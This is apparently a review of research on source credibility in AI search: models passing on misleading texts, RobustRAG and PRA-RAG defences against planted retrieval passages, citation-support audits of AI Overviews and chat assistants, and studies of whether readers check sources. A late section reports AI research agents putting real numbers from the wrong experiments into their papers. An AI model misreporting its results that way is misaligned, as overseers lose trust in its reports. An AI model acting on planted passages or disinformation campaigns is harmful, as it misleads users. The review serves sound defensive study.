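In 2025, Schlichtkrull tested whether a language model would use good information about a source if it were available. The test had 60 scenarios, ten each about finance, healthcare, law, charity, politics and useless products. In each one, a model received a user's task and a misleading text that it had supposedly found while researching, and had to answer yes or no to whether it should pass the text on to the user. One text advertised an investment service with "consistent 8-12% monthly returns".

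When the prompt contained no refutation or warning, 19 models each passed on between 62 and 98 percent of the misleading texts. Other conditions added a sentence refuting the text, a warning about its source, or both. The table shows the share of misleading texts that five of the models passed on.

| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
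| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models. This is a little surprising, since the fact-check directly refutes the text. A model may treat a refutation as one side of a dispute but a warning as a reason to discard the whole document, though the experiment doesn't test this.

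Schlichtkrull created the fact-checks and warnings and placed them in the prompt, under the headings "FACT-CHECK" and "SOURCE WARNING". All of them were relevant and correct. The experiment therefore shows that models can use such information, but it didn't test whether they can find it or recognise when it is wrong. A system that had to find its own warnings would do worse. If it found a good one for only half of the texts, GPT-4.1's rates in the table imply that it would still pass on about 58 percent.

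The scenarios also included no accurate documents, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything that came with a warning. Llama 3.1 8B may have recognized which warnings mattered, or it may just have tended to reject any document with a warning. Telling these apart would require attaching false warnings to good pages, as a dishonest competitor might do.

General advice to be sceptical had less effect. Grok 3 passed on 92 percent of the texts with a basic prompt and 65 percent with the official instructions its developer used on the social network X, which include "do not blindly trust sources". Removing the advice about sources from those instructions raised the rate only to 70 percent, so most of the improvement came from something else in them. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may pass on fewer such texts.

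### Answering from each document separately

Some defences don't try to identify the bad document. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups and has a model answer the question from each group separately. In one version, a program then extracts the keywords from every answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without being given the passages again.

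Suppose a search for the world's highest mountain returns ten passages, one of them a fabrication that names Mount Fuji. If each passage forms its own group, "Everest" can appear in up to nine answers but "Fuji" in only one. An ordinary system reads all ten passages together, so a persuasive fabrication might override the rest. With separate groups, the fabrication can't affect the answers from the other groups, however it is worded.

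Researchers can prove that some of RobustRAG's answers will stay correct whatever a planted passage contains. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, and the researchers could guarantee a correct answer for 38 percent. An ordinary system answered 69 percent correctly, with no guarantee. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

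The guarantee holds only if useful genuine passages outnumber the planted ones, a limit that no algorithm of this kind can remove. Genuine passages that don't answer the question don't count, so if only two of the ten passages correctly name the mountain, two fabrications are enough to match them. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one planted passage in ten, which they consider realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results.

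Even without an attacker, however, searches for popular false claims often return more support than independent refutation, as Glockner and colleagues found. RobustRAG would then prevent the minority of correct passages from changing the wrong answer.

A newer method needs an even larger share of genuine passages. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible combination of a fixed number of passages and represents each combination as a list of numbers. It then finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations and builds the model's input from the combination at its centre. The guarantee holds only if more than half of all combinations contain no planted passages.

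Ten passages form 45 pairs. Two planted passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21. If the method uses groups of three instead, it tolerates just one planted passage, because two would leave only 56 clean groups out of 120. On one set of search questions with 20 percent of the passages poisoned, the method answered 71 percent correctly and the attack succeeded only 1 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far planted passages can shift the combined text's meaning, but the method still preserves any mistake that the genuine passages share.

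Both guarantees also depend on the number of passages rather than the number of independent origins. A news agency report that appears on six sites counts as six genuine passages, and one person who runs six websites can plant six passages. Merging passages that share an origin before counting them would help, but this requires the same copy detection as truth discovery.

A system can also leave the disagreement unresolved. Biswas and Uzuner record how confident a model is in its verdict when it uses evidence from only one source at a time (Wikipedia, PubMed or Google), and display the differences. Users can then see a conflict that a single combined verdict would hide, though the differences don't show which source to believe.

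### When a rating doesn't fit the page

A site's rating is an average over everything it publishes. Suppose a news site is right only half the time about its largest advertiser, but 97 percent of the time about everything else. If 5 percent of its articles concern that company, it is still right almost 95 percent of the time overall. Anyone citing the site in the company's favour, however, will choose from that 5 percent. Schlichtkrull found that human-written background checks included warnings that a single credibility category can't express, such as that readers shouldn't trust a source specifically on healthcare or on a particular advertiser.

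A source can also build a good record so that people will believe a later false claim. Suppose a source is right 99 percent of the time because it has published thousands of easily checked facts, and it then makes one profitable false claim. Two independent sources, each right 80 percent of the time, contradict it. With even prior odds, the formula for independent sources gives odds of 99 to 16 in favour of the false claim, or a probability of 86 percent. The calculation assumes that the source is as reliable on this claim as it was on the earlier ones, even though it now has a reason to lie.

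A site's rating can be wrong for a single page, as retracted papers show. A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. In 1998 *The Lancet*, one of the most respected medical journals, published a study by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010. A site rating would count in the study's favour. A support check would also pass the claims the study made in 1998, because its text still supports them.

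Finding the problem requires checking the individual paper, which is feasible because journals publish retraction notices and public databases collect them. But the system must look up the paper's current status each time it uses the paper, because a copy saved in 2009 has no retraction notice. Ideally, it should also check the studies that a paper cites, since a later review that relied on a retracted study may never have been corrected. Retraction doesn't prove a claim false, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or for publishing the same results twice. Many mistaken papers are also never retracted.

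Simple rules about dates don't solve this. In Bukke and colleagues' system, a page scores highest if its date matches the median date of the search results, and it loses 1/365 of a point for each day of difference, down to a set minimum. This helps exclude old reports of similar events, but a correction that appears six months after the original stories scores only about 0.5, and an undated page scores zero. Always preferring the newest page would fail in other cases, such as when a new website repeats an old rumour.

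### A rating is also a claim

Any rating or background check makes claims about a source, and those claims need evidence too. Someone who doubts a newspaper may also doubt the website that rates it, and then whoever vouches for that website. Schlichtkrull acknowledges this objection and concludes that a background check can establish trust only if the user already trusts some sources. One proposed solution is an interactive check that users can expand until they reach something they accept.

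The experiments on background checks score a generated check by how well it matches Media Bias/Fact Check's report on the same source. Volunteers wrote these reports, which may be biased or incomplete. The score therefore measures whether one website supports the background check, not whether the check is true. A model that repeated a mistake in the report would score higher than one that corrected it.

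Ratings can still be useful despite this objection. It is often easier to establish who owns a newspaper than whether its report from a war zone is accurate, and people who disagree about the war may agree about the owner. Deceiving a system also takes more work if it consults separate evidence about the publisher, because the deceiver must fabricate a reputation as well as an article. But this advantage shrinks if that evidence comes from the same web search as the article, since someone who planted the article can also plant a page praising the publisher.

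People who start with different trusted sources can end up with different ratings even if they follow the same procedure correctly. A company that adds source ratings to its assistant therefore has to decide whose judgement to rely on, and some of its users will reject that choice.

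## Audits of AI search and chat assistants

Researchers also audit the products people use every day by sending them questions and checking the pages they cite. The most widely seen is Google's AI Overviews, answers that the Gemini model writes from web pages and that appear above the ordinary search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) puts the audience for AI Overviews at 2.5 billion people a month. Its audit measured source quality, support and accuracy on the same answers, whereas most others measured only one or two of these.

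### How often the cited pages support the answers

A link can't support a claim if the page it points to never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 53,090 links from ten models and research agents, and another 168,021 from three models answering academic questions. Between 5 and 18 percent of the links didn't work, and between 3 and 13 percent had probably never worked, since the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no record of them.

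For working links, published support rates range from under 40 to almost 90 percent. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report the highest rate in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sent Google 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into short claims and compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0 percent lacked support: no cited page mentioned 7.0 percent, at least one page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the pages disagreed about 1.4 percent. In one unsupported claim, an overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited text said that it would only loop around it.

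The 11 percent could be too high. The researchers didn't read social media pages, and if those pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. The rate could also be too low. Human reviewers confirmed 98 of 100 verdicts, but only 20 of the 100 came from the "clear" category, which contains 85 percent of all claims, and one of those 20 was too generous.

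Agnoli and colleagues found a much lower support rate for the same product. On September 16–18, 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and received 3,481 overviews. They used HallOumi, an openly available classifier, to compare each statement with the pages attached to it. It classified 47.1 percent of the 12,175 statements it could score as supported.

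The researchers then checked 100 statements by hand. HallOumi had recognised 51 of the 67 that had support (a sensitivity of 0.761) and 30 of the 33 that didn't (a specificity of 0.909). Since it missed support more often than it invented it, they corrected the overall rate with a standard formula:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.380/0.670, or 56.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 45.3 to 68.6. In one unsupported statement, an overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. Another 20.8 percent of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

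Three further audits cover chat assistants and research agents. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built the CiteTrace dataset by sending 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange advice forums to ten models with web search, which produced 761,495 citations that could be evaluated. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models as research agents. It calls its result "factual accuracy", but its judge checks only whether the cited page supports the sentence.

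| Audit | Answers | Pages used to check a claim | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews on trending searches | All pages the overview cites | 89% |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Four assistants on debunked claims | Pages cited for that passage, or all cited pages if it has none | 74–86% |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models on forum questions | The page cited in that sentence | 69% |
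| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews on health questions | Pages attached to that statement | 57% (corrected) |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven leading models as research agents | The page cited for that sentence | 39–77% |

One reason for the spread is that the audits differ in which pages they check. Suppose an overview cites eight pages, and a statement linked to the second one appears only on the fifth. Xu and colleagues would count it as supported, and Agnoli and colleagues would not. The first rule is better for checking whether the answer has a basis in its sources, and the second for checking whether readers will find the statement at the link.

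Subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference between the two audits of AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found support for 95 percent of health claims, their best result for any topic. But those claims came from only 74 overviews for trending searches, whereas HealthBench questions average 44 words and often describe a patient's situation. An evaluation by the company Oumi, which *The New York Times* reported in April 2026, used the same HallOumi classifier on AI Overviews and found 67 percent support, so the type of question matters. Running both checking procedures on the same overviews would show how much of the difference comes from their rules.

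The audits also differ in how strictly they treat partial support. Agnoli and colleagues pass a statement if at least half of its factual sentences have support. Seo and colleagues use five grades and fail only the two lowest. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and they fail a sentence if the judge is uncertain. Agnoli and colleagues also left out 2,618 statements because a page that might have supported them wouldn't load. HallOumi's raw rate would be 39 percent if none of these statements had support and 56 percent if all of them did.

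Results for whole answers look much worse than results for single claims. The best-known example is SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of medical answers by Wu and colleagues. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve documents. *The Citation Accuracy Crisis*, from Everything PR News, reports that between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported. Xu and colleagues quote the same range as a share of statements, which would be a far worse result. In their own data, 11 percent of claims lacked support, but 58 percent of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

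A single model's support rate can change with the number of tool calls it is allowed. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80 to 58 percent. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have read many pages. The sources cited in AI Overviews also change over time. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later date and got an overview both times, the two overviews cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24 percent of cases.

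### Whether AI Overviews cite better pages than ordinary search

Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more credible sites than the rest of Google's first page, while Agnoli and colleagues found that they cite slightly less credible ones. Most of this disagreement comes from which search results each study used for comparison.

Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and crowd ratings of websites (Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41). For each search, they compared the average score of the overview's sources with that of the ordinary results.

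| Ordinary results included | Overview's sources | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The overviews' sources are slightly less credible than the first search result, and they are more credible only when the comparison extends far down the page, where many links lead to social media. Half of all first-page links went to sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14 percent of the overviews' citations.

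Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with the first five results, leaving out videos. They scored pages on six criteria from two checklists for health websites, such as whether a page names a qualified author, gives a date and discloses its funding. Ordinary results did better on four criteria and about equally well on the other two. The differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, accounted for 8.0 percent of ordinary results and 4.7 percent of the overviews' citations, while the commercial site WebMD accounted for 1.4 and 2.0 percent.

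For the first five results, ordinary search did slightly better in both audits. The comparison also depends on the rating used, since Xu and colleagues found no clear difference between the overviews and the full first page when they used a score based on links between news sites. Neither audit measured whether the pages were accurate.

### When support comes from an unsuitable source

Xu and colleagues state that the credibility of sources is largely independent of how well they support the answers citing them, which would mean that a support rate tells users little about source quality. They give no correlation between the two, however, and their figures by topic suggest that there may be some relation. The five topics with the highest support rates (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. Topics differ in many other ways, though,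 so this is weak evidence about individual answers.

CiteTrace provides weak evidence for the opposite. Seo and colleagues scored each source by whether its type suits the subject; a personal blog may be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. Overall, 30.6 percent of citations misrepresented the source or had no basis in it, and 27.1 percent came from an unsuitable source. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources less often than Claude Haiku (8.0 versus 30.1 percent of citations) but misrepresented its sources more often (42.3 versus 12.3 percent). Choosing between the two by support rate would therefore favor Claude Haiku, which cited unsuitable sources almost four times as often as GPT-5.

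The researchers also scored whether a source's purpose fits the question, and 5.1 percent of citations failed this test. They conclude that the three types of failure are independent because 0.42 percent of citations fail in all three ways, exactly the product of the separate rates. But their other percentages imply that about 6.6 percent of citations both misrepresent the source and come from an unsuitable one, compared with the 8.3 percent expected if these failures were independent. About 24 percent of citations to unsuitable sources misrepresented them, against 33 percent of citations to suitable ones. Part of this difference probably comes from the mix of models. Blogs may also be easier to summarise correctly than research papers or official documents.

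Seo and colleagues attribute 88 to 96 percent of the variation in citation quality to the company that provides the model, and they suspect that the company's search system is the cause. But we can't tell from ten models and five companies whether the cause is the search system or something else that a company's models have in common.

Vykopal and colleagues directly measured how much support came from unreliable sites. In the second half of 2025, they put each of their 100 claims to ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and with GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat through the standard web interfaces. They worded each claim six ways, three as a user who wanted to verify it and three as a user who already believed it. They rated sources mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check and used a language model to test support.

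| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with support from any cited page | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Statements with support from credible sites | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |
| Statements with support from low-credibility sites | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Conversations that cite a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

Low-credibility sites supported few statements on average, but those statements were concentrated in some answers. When Qwen Chat cited at least one such site, these sites supported about 60 percent of the statements in that answer. The wording of the question had only a small effect on how often assistants cited low-credibility sites. For GPT-4o, they made up 1.8 percent of citations when the user wanted to check a claim and 2.7 percent when the user believed it.

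The assistants would probably do worse on new rumours, because fact-checkers had already published articles about every claim tested. Vykopal and colleagues reworded the claims to make those articles harder to find, but 89 percent of the ChatGPT conversations still cited at least one fact-checking site. Glockner and colleagues found that existing fact-checks leak into datasets in the same way. Vykopal and colleagues also didn't score whether the assistants reached the right verdict.

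### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Reports about its influence on AI can easily conflate what the network published, what assistants cited and what assistants repeated as true.

Vykopal and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Sadeghi and Blachez that describes attempts to flood AI systems with false content. The number of articles published indicates how much effort went into a campaign, but assistants may never retrieve most of them.

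In their own audit, they put 20 claims from Russian disinformation campaigns about the war in Ukraine to the assistants in about 480 conversations. The answers cited around 130 disinformation sources, and roughly three quarters of these (about 100) had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. The Pravda network's share may be smaller, because that count covers all such outlets. Depending on the assistant, low-credibility sites made up between 1.5 and 4.6 percent of the rated citations on this topic. The rate for ordinary questions about the war could be lower, because the audit's questions repeated the campaigns' own claims.

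The audit does not report how often assistants repeated the propaganda as true. An assistant may cite a propaganda site to show where a rumour started and then reject the rumour. The support scores exclude statements that only report what others claim. Of the remaining statements about the war, low-credibility sites supported between 0.2 and 3.2 percent. Some of those statements may be true, since propaganda sites also publish correct names and dates. To measure repetition, somebody would have to read the answers and record whether each one endorsed the false claim.

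### Support and accuracy on health questions

Agnoli and colleagues could compare support with accuracy because each HealthBench question has its own scoring criteria, with a median of 12. One criterion, for example, awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check which criteria each overview met. In an earlier test on 3,000 answers, its ratings had agreed with physicians' ratings slightly more than the physicians' ratings agreed with each other.

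The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs a physician would expect. Physicians had listed specific false or dangerous claims to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2 percent of those overviews contained at least one such claim, such as advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

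An overview's support rate did not predict its combined score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation between the two was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between support rate and accuracy alone was also 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4 percent on the combined measure, and those with citations scored 39.2 percent.

One possible explanation is that Gemini mostly answers from what it learned in training and adds citations afterwards, the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described. This would explain why so many statements don't appear on the cited pages and why answers without citations do just as well. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, an analysis of about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models, reports that Gemini produced 34 percent of its responses without explicitly fetching any page, which makes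 this explanation more plausible. But those conversations took place on LMArena, a site for comparing models, and AI Overviews may work differently.

The scores of the uncited overviews are weak evidence for this explanation. An overview may draw on pages that it doesn't cite. The uncited overviews also answered different questions, which were longer, more complex and more often high-risk. Overviews tended to score lower on complex questions and higher on high-risk ones, so the two groups' similar scores could be a coincidence. Agnoli and colleagues point out that a proper test would compare the overviews with Gemini's answers to the same questions without search.

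Widespread errors in the sources could also break the link between support and accuracy, but this explanation is unlikely because the most cited sites were those of the US National Institutes of Health, Cleveland Clinic and Mayo Clinic. Scores rose slightly with ratings on one of the two website checklists (a correlation of 0.10) and fell slightly with ratings on the other (−0.05). The checklists record things like named authors and dates, so they don't measure how many of the pages were wrong.

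Support would also predict little about whether a claim is true if both the sources and the model's memory were usually right. In the earlier formula, support helps only to the extent that r, the chance that a supported claim is true, exceeds b, the chance that an unsupported one is. If Gemini is accurate on basic medicine even without sources, b may be almost as high as r. Of the 861 overviews that graders checked for factual errors in general, 93.4 percent passed. But that check was lenient. Among the overviews that passed it and also had a list of specific claims to avoid, 28 percent contained one of those claims.

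Errors by the classifier could hide a real relation, but probably not a strong one. In the 100 statements checked by hand, HallOumi's verdicts correlated with the human verdicts at about 0.63. If its errors are random, they would shrink a true correlation to about 63 percent of its size. The 95 percent interval for the measured correlation runs from −0.02 to 0.05, so the upper end would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.08. GPT-4.1's grading is also noisy. If that noise shrank the correlation by another 40 percent, the upper end would correspond to about 0.13.

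For questions of 44 words or fewer, which are closer to normal searches, the measured correlation was 0.06, with an upper end of 0.12. The same corrections would raise that upper end to about 0.3, which is no longer negligible. These corrections assume that HallOumi's errors are unrelated to answer quality. If HallOumi missed support more often in good answers, for instance because they paraphrase more, the real correlation could be even stronger.

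The scoring may be the most important reason for the lack of correlation. Missing content accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and false statements for 11 percent. Suppose an overview about a headache makes three true statements, each supported by its citation, but doesn't mention that a sudden, severe headache can be an emergency. Its support rate is 100 percent, but its accuracy score is low. Another overview could give the warning without a citation and score well.

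The result is therefore good evidence that a support rate doesn't identify the better health answers. It is much weaker evidence that supported statements are no more likely to be true than unsupported ones, because nobody judged each statement's truth separately. A more direct test would check how often the cited pages supported the false or dangerous claims that physicians had listed.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

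When an AI agent runs experiments and writes a paper about them, the evidence for its numbers is in its own result files. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, nine agents each wrote papers on 15 research problems, and an AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. Commentators often call such failures fabrication. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of 256 numbers in 18 of the papers. Of these numbers, 211 were reported results.

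| Origin of the number | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The result that the paper describes | 158 |
| A different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| No source found in the files | 6 |

After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81 percent of the unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files 0.045 was a standard deviation from another run. Another reported an overhead factor of 1.57, and the only match was a record of a step taking 1.57 seconds. The six numbers without a source may not be invented either, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

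A check that only looks for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers, which makes it nearly useless here. A language model that saw the surrounding text and the three best matches from the files did better, but it still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers. Web answers can also misplace numbers, and Xu and colleagues told their checker to check that each number belonged to the right person or thing.

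Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It also checks whether nearby false values would match just as well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, it traced 78 correctly. But it certifies only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of those it rejects are also traceable, so a rejection is a reason to look at the files, not proof of an error. A certified number can also be wrong, because a bug in the experiment could produce a false result that the paper reports accurately.

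## Studies of whether readers check the sources

A system that checks only whether sources support a claim leaves readers to judge whether the sources are right. Readers have to look at the sources to do that, and browsing records show how often they click on them.

### Clicks on cited pages and on ordinary results

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of their visits to results pages that had one. If summaries also appeared in 18 percent of all visits to results pages, the whole group clicked on a cited source about 160 times that month.

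The 1 percent is approximate. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see what each results page contained, and some summaries may have changed by then. They recorded only the first three links in each summary, so they missed clicks on later ones. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it as a click on the summary, which could make the figure too high. The data also can't show whether people who clicked compared the page with the summary.

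People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that this difference remained after they adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. They point out that observational data can't show that the summaries caused the difference.

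Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to test the cause. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest went to Google's conversational AI Mode. Over 95 percent of the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

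| | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: visits with a click on a source cited in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Pew: visits with a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |

The last two rows cover only searches for which Google produced an overview, whether or not the extension hid it. Overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8 percent. On searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

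The 38 percent doesn't measure how many people stopped checking citations. People whose overviews were hidden had no AI answer to check, so they made their extra clicks to find information. The count also includes clicks made anywhere on the results page for any reason. A click on an ordinary result can also lead to a cited page. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews on health questions cited 44 percent of the first five ordinary results.

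Links inside the overviews received about 8 percent of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that this was higher than Pew's figure, but Pew's 1 percent is a share of visits. As a share of clicks on pages with a summary, Pew's figure would be about 11 percent. Agarwal and Sen's 8 percent works out at about 3 clicks on a cited source per 100 searches with an overview if it refers only to clicks on those searches, or about 10 if it refers to clicks on all searches.

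Hiding the overviews did not change how people rated the quality of the information they found or how easy it was to find. They gave these ratings after two weeks, and nobody tested whether the answers they found were correct.

People who rarely click on sources aren't necessarily careless, because many searches are about things that hardly matter. But people may also click rarely when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, without mentioning the references. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. The students all came from one university, and such a small sample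 is only weak evidence of what other people would do.

### How citations change trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people, recruited online, to submit ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw citations taken from the top Google results for the answer, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

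Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with none. The paper's abstract reports that citations increased trust even when they were random, but a difference of 0.13 is too small to establish this, given the variation in the ratings.

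The researchers counted participants as checking a citation if they moved the mouse over its number, which showed the web address. They did not report whether anyone opened a page. By this generous standard, participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10 percent. About 42 percent of participants who saw citations checked at least once.

People gave lower ratings to answers they checked. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as Ding and colleagues suggest. When people checked answers with random citations, they rated them 7.55 on average, about the same as answers with no citations. Discovering a random citation did not noticeably lower people's trust in later answers.

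Checking can't explain much of the 0.27-point difference in average ratings between random and relevant citations. Anyone who didn't hover saw the same numbers in both cases, and people hovered too rarely to shift the average that much. Much of the difference may be due to chance, especially because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed AI Overviews on nine topics to 4,927 people representative of the adult US population. Adding references increased both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and broken or invented links increased them about as much as valid ones. The effect was larger for people with less education.

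This experiment measured trust, not whether people reached correct conclusions, and several of its questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime, have no simple right answer. But if a broken link doesn't lower people's trust, a working link to an inaccurate page probably won't either, because it gives them less reason to be suspicious.

Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed the AI's confidence in each part of an answer. The highlighting reduced trust whether the confidence was high or low. A company that wants to keep its users' trust therefore has more reason to add links than to show uncertainty.

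### Checking claims with passages and explanations

An experiment from the early days of ChatGPT tested how well people judge claims when the evidence is already in front of them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people recruited online 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia for a game in which they tried to fool those checking them. One group of 16 saw only the claims. The other four groups, of the same size, also saw one of the following:

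- the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia
- ChatGPT's verdict on the claim and its explanation, based on those paragraphs
- two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false
- the paragraphs together with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, which cited them

People were right 59 percent of the time when they saw only the claim, 73 percent with the paragraphs and 74 percent with ChatGPT's explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But the explanation's benefit depended on whether ChatGPT was right, which it was for 78 percent of the claims.

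| What people saw with the claim | People right when ChatGPT was right | People right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

On these figures, people make more correct judgements with a single explanation than with the paragraphs if the model is right more than about 70 percent of the time. Newer models are more accurate, so they would probably help people more on average. People would still tend to accept the remaining errors, unless they have become more cautious since 2023.

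The last row most closely resembles an assistant's answer with citations. People in that group took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the paragraphs. When ChatGPT was wrong, they still did somewhat worse than people who saw the paragraphs alone, though with 16 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. When they rejected a wrong explanation, they usually did so because of something in the paragraphs.

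When ChatGPT argued both sides, people relied less on its wrong explanations but were less accurate in cases where its single explanation would have been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in wins. The explanation in favour repeated this and attributed it to Wikipedia, while the explanation against gave his correct rank, fifth. Unlike the judges in the story debates, readers had no verified quotations to resolve the disagreement, and they most often chose the explanation that seemed more convincing.

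Si and colleagues treated Wikipedia as correct, so their experiment tests whether people notice when an explanation misrepresents its source, not whether they would notice an error in Wikipedia. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares similar aids for judging AI answers about an article: the full PDF, three closely matching paragraphs, or a model's explanation. It can also show which aid helps readers notice when an answer misrepresents the article, but not whether they would question the article itself.

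### When the answer is false

*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether readers question a false answer. Participants answered health questions using an ordinary page of links, a page with an AI Overview, or a conversational assistant. They gave fewer correct answers when the overview contained a wrong answer. They also visited few pages, mainly because, according to the researchers, search snippets can often answer yes-or-no questions. The comparison is between right and wrong overviews, so it doesn't show how much people were misled by sources that agreed with a wrong overview.

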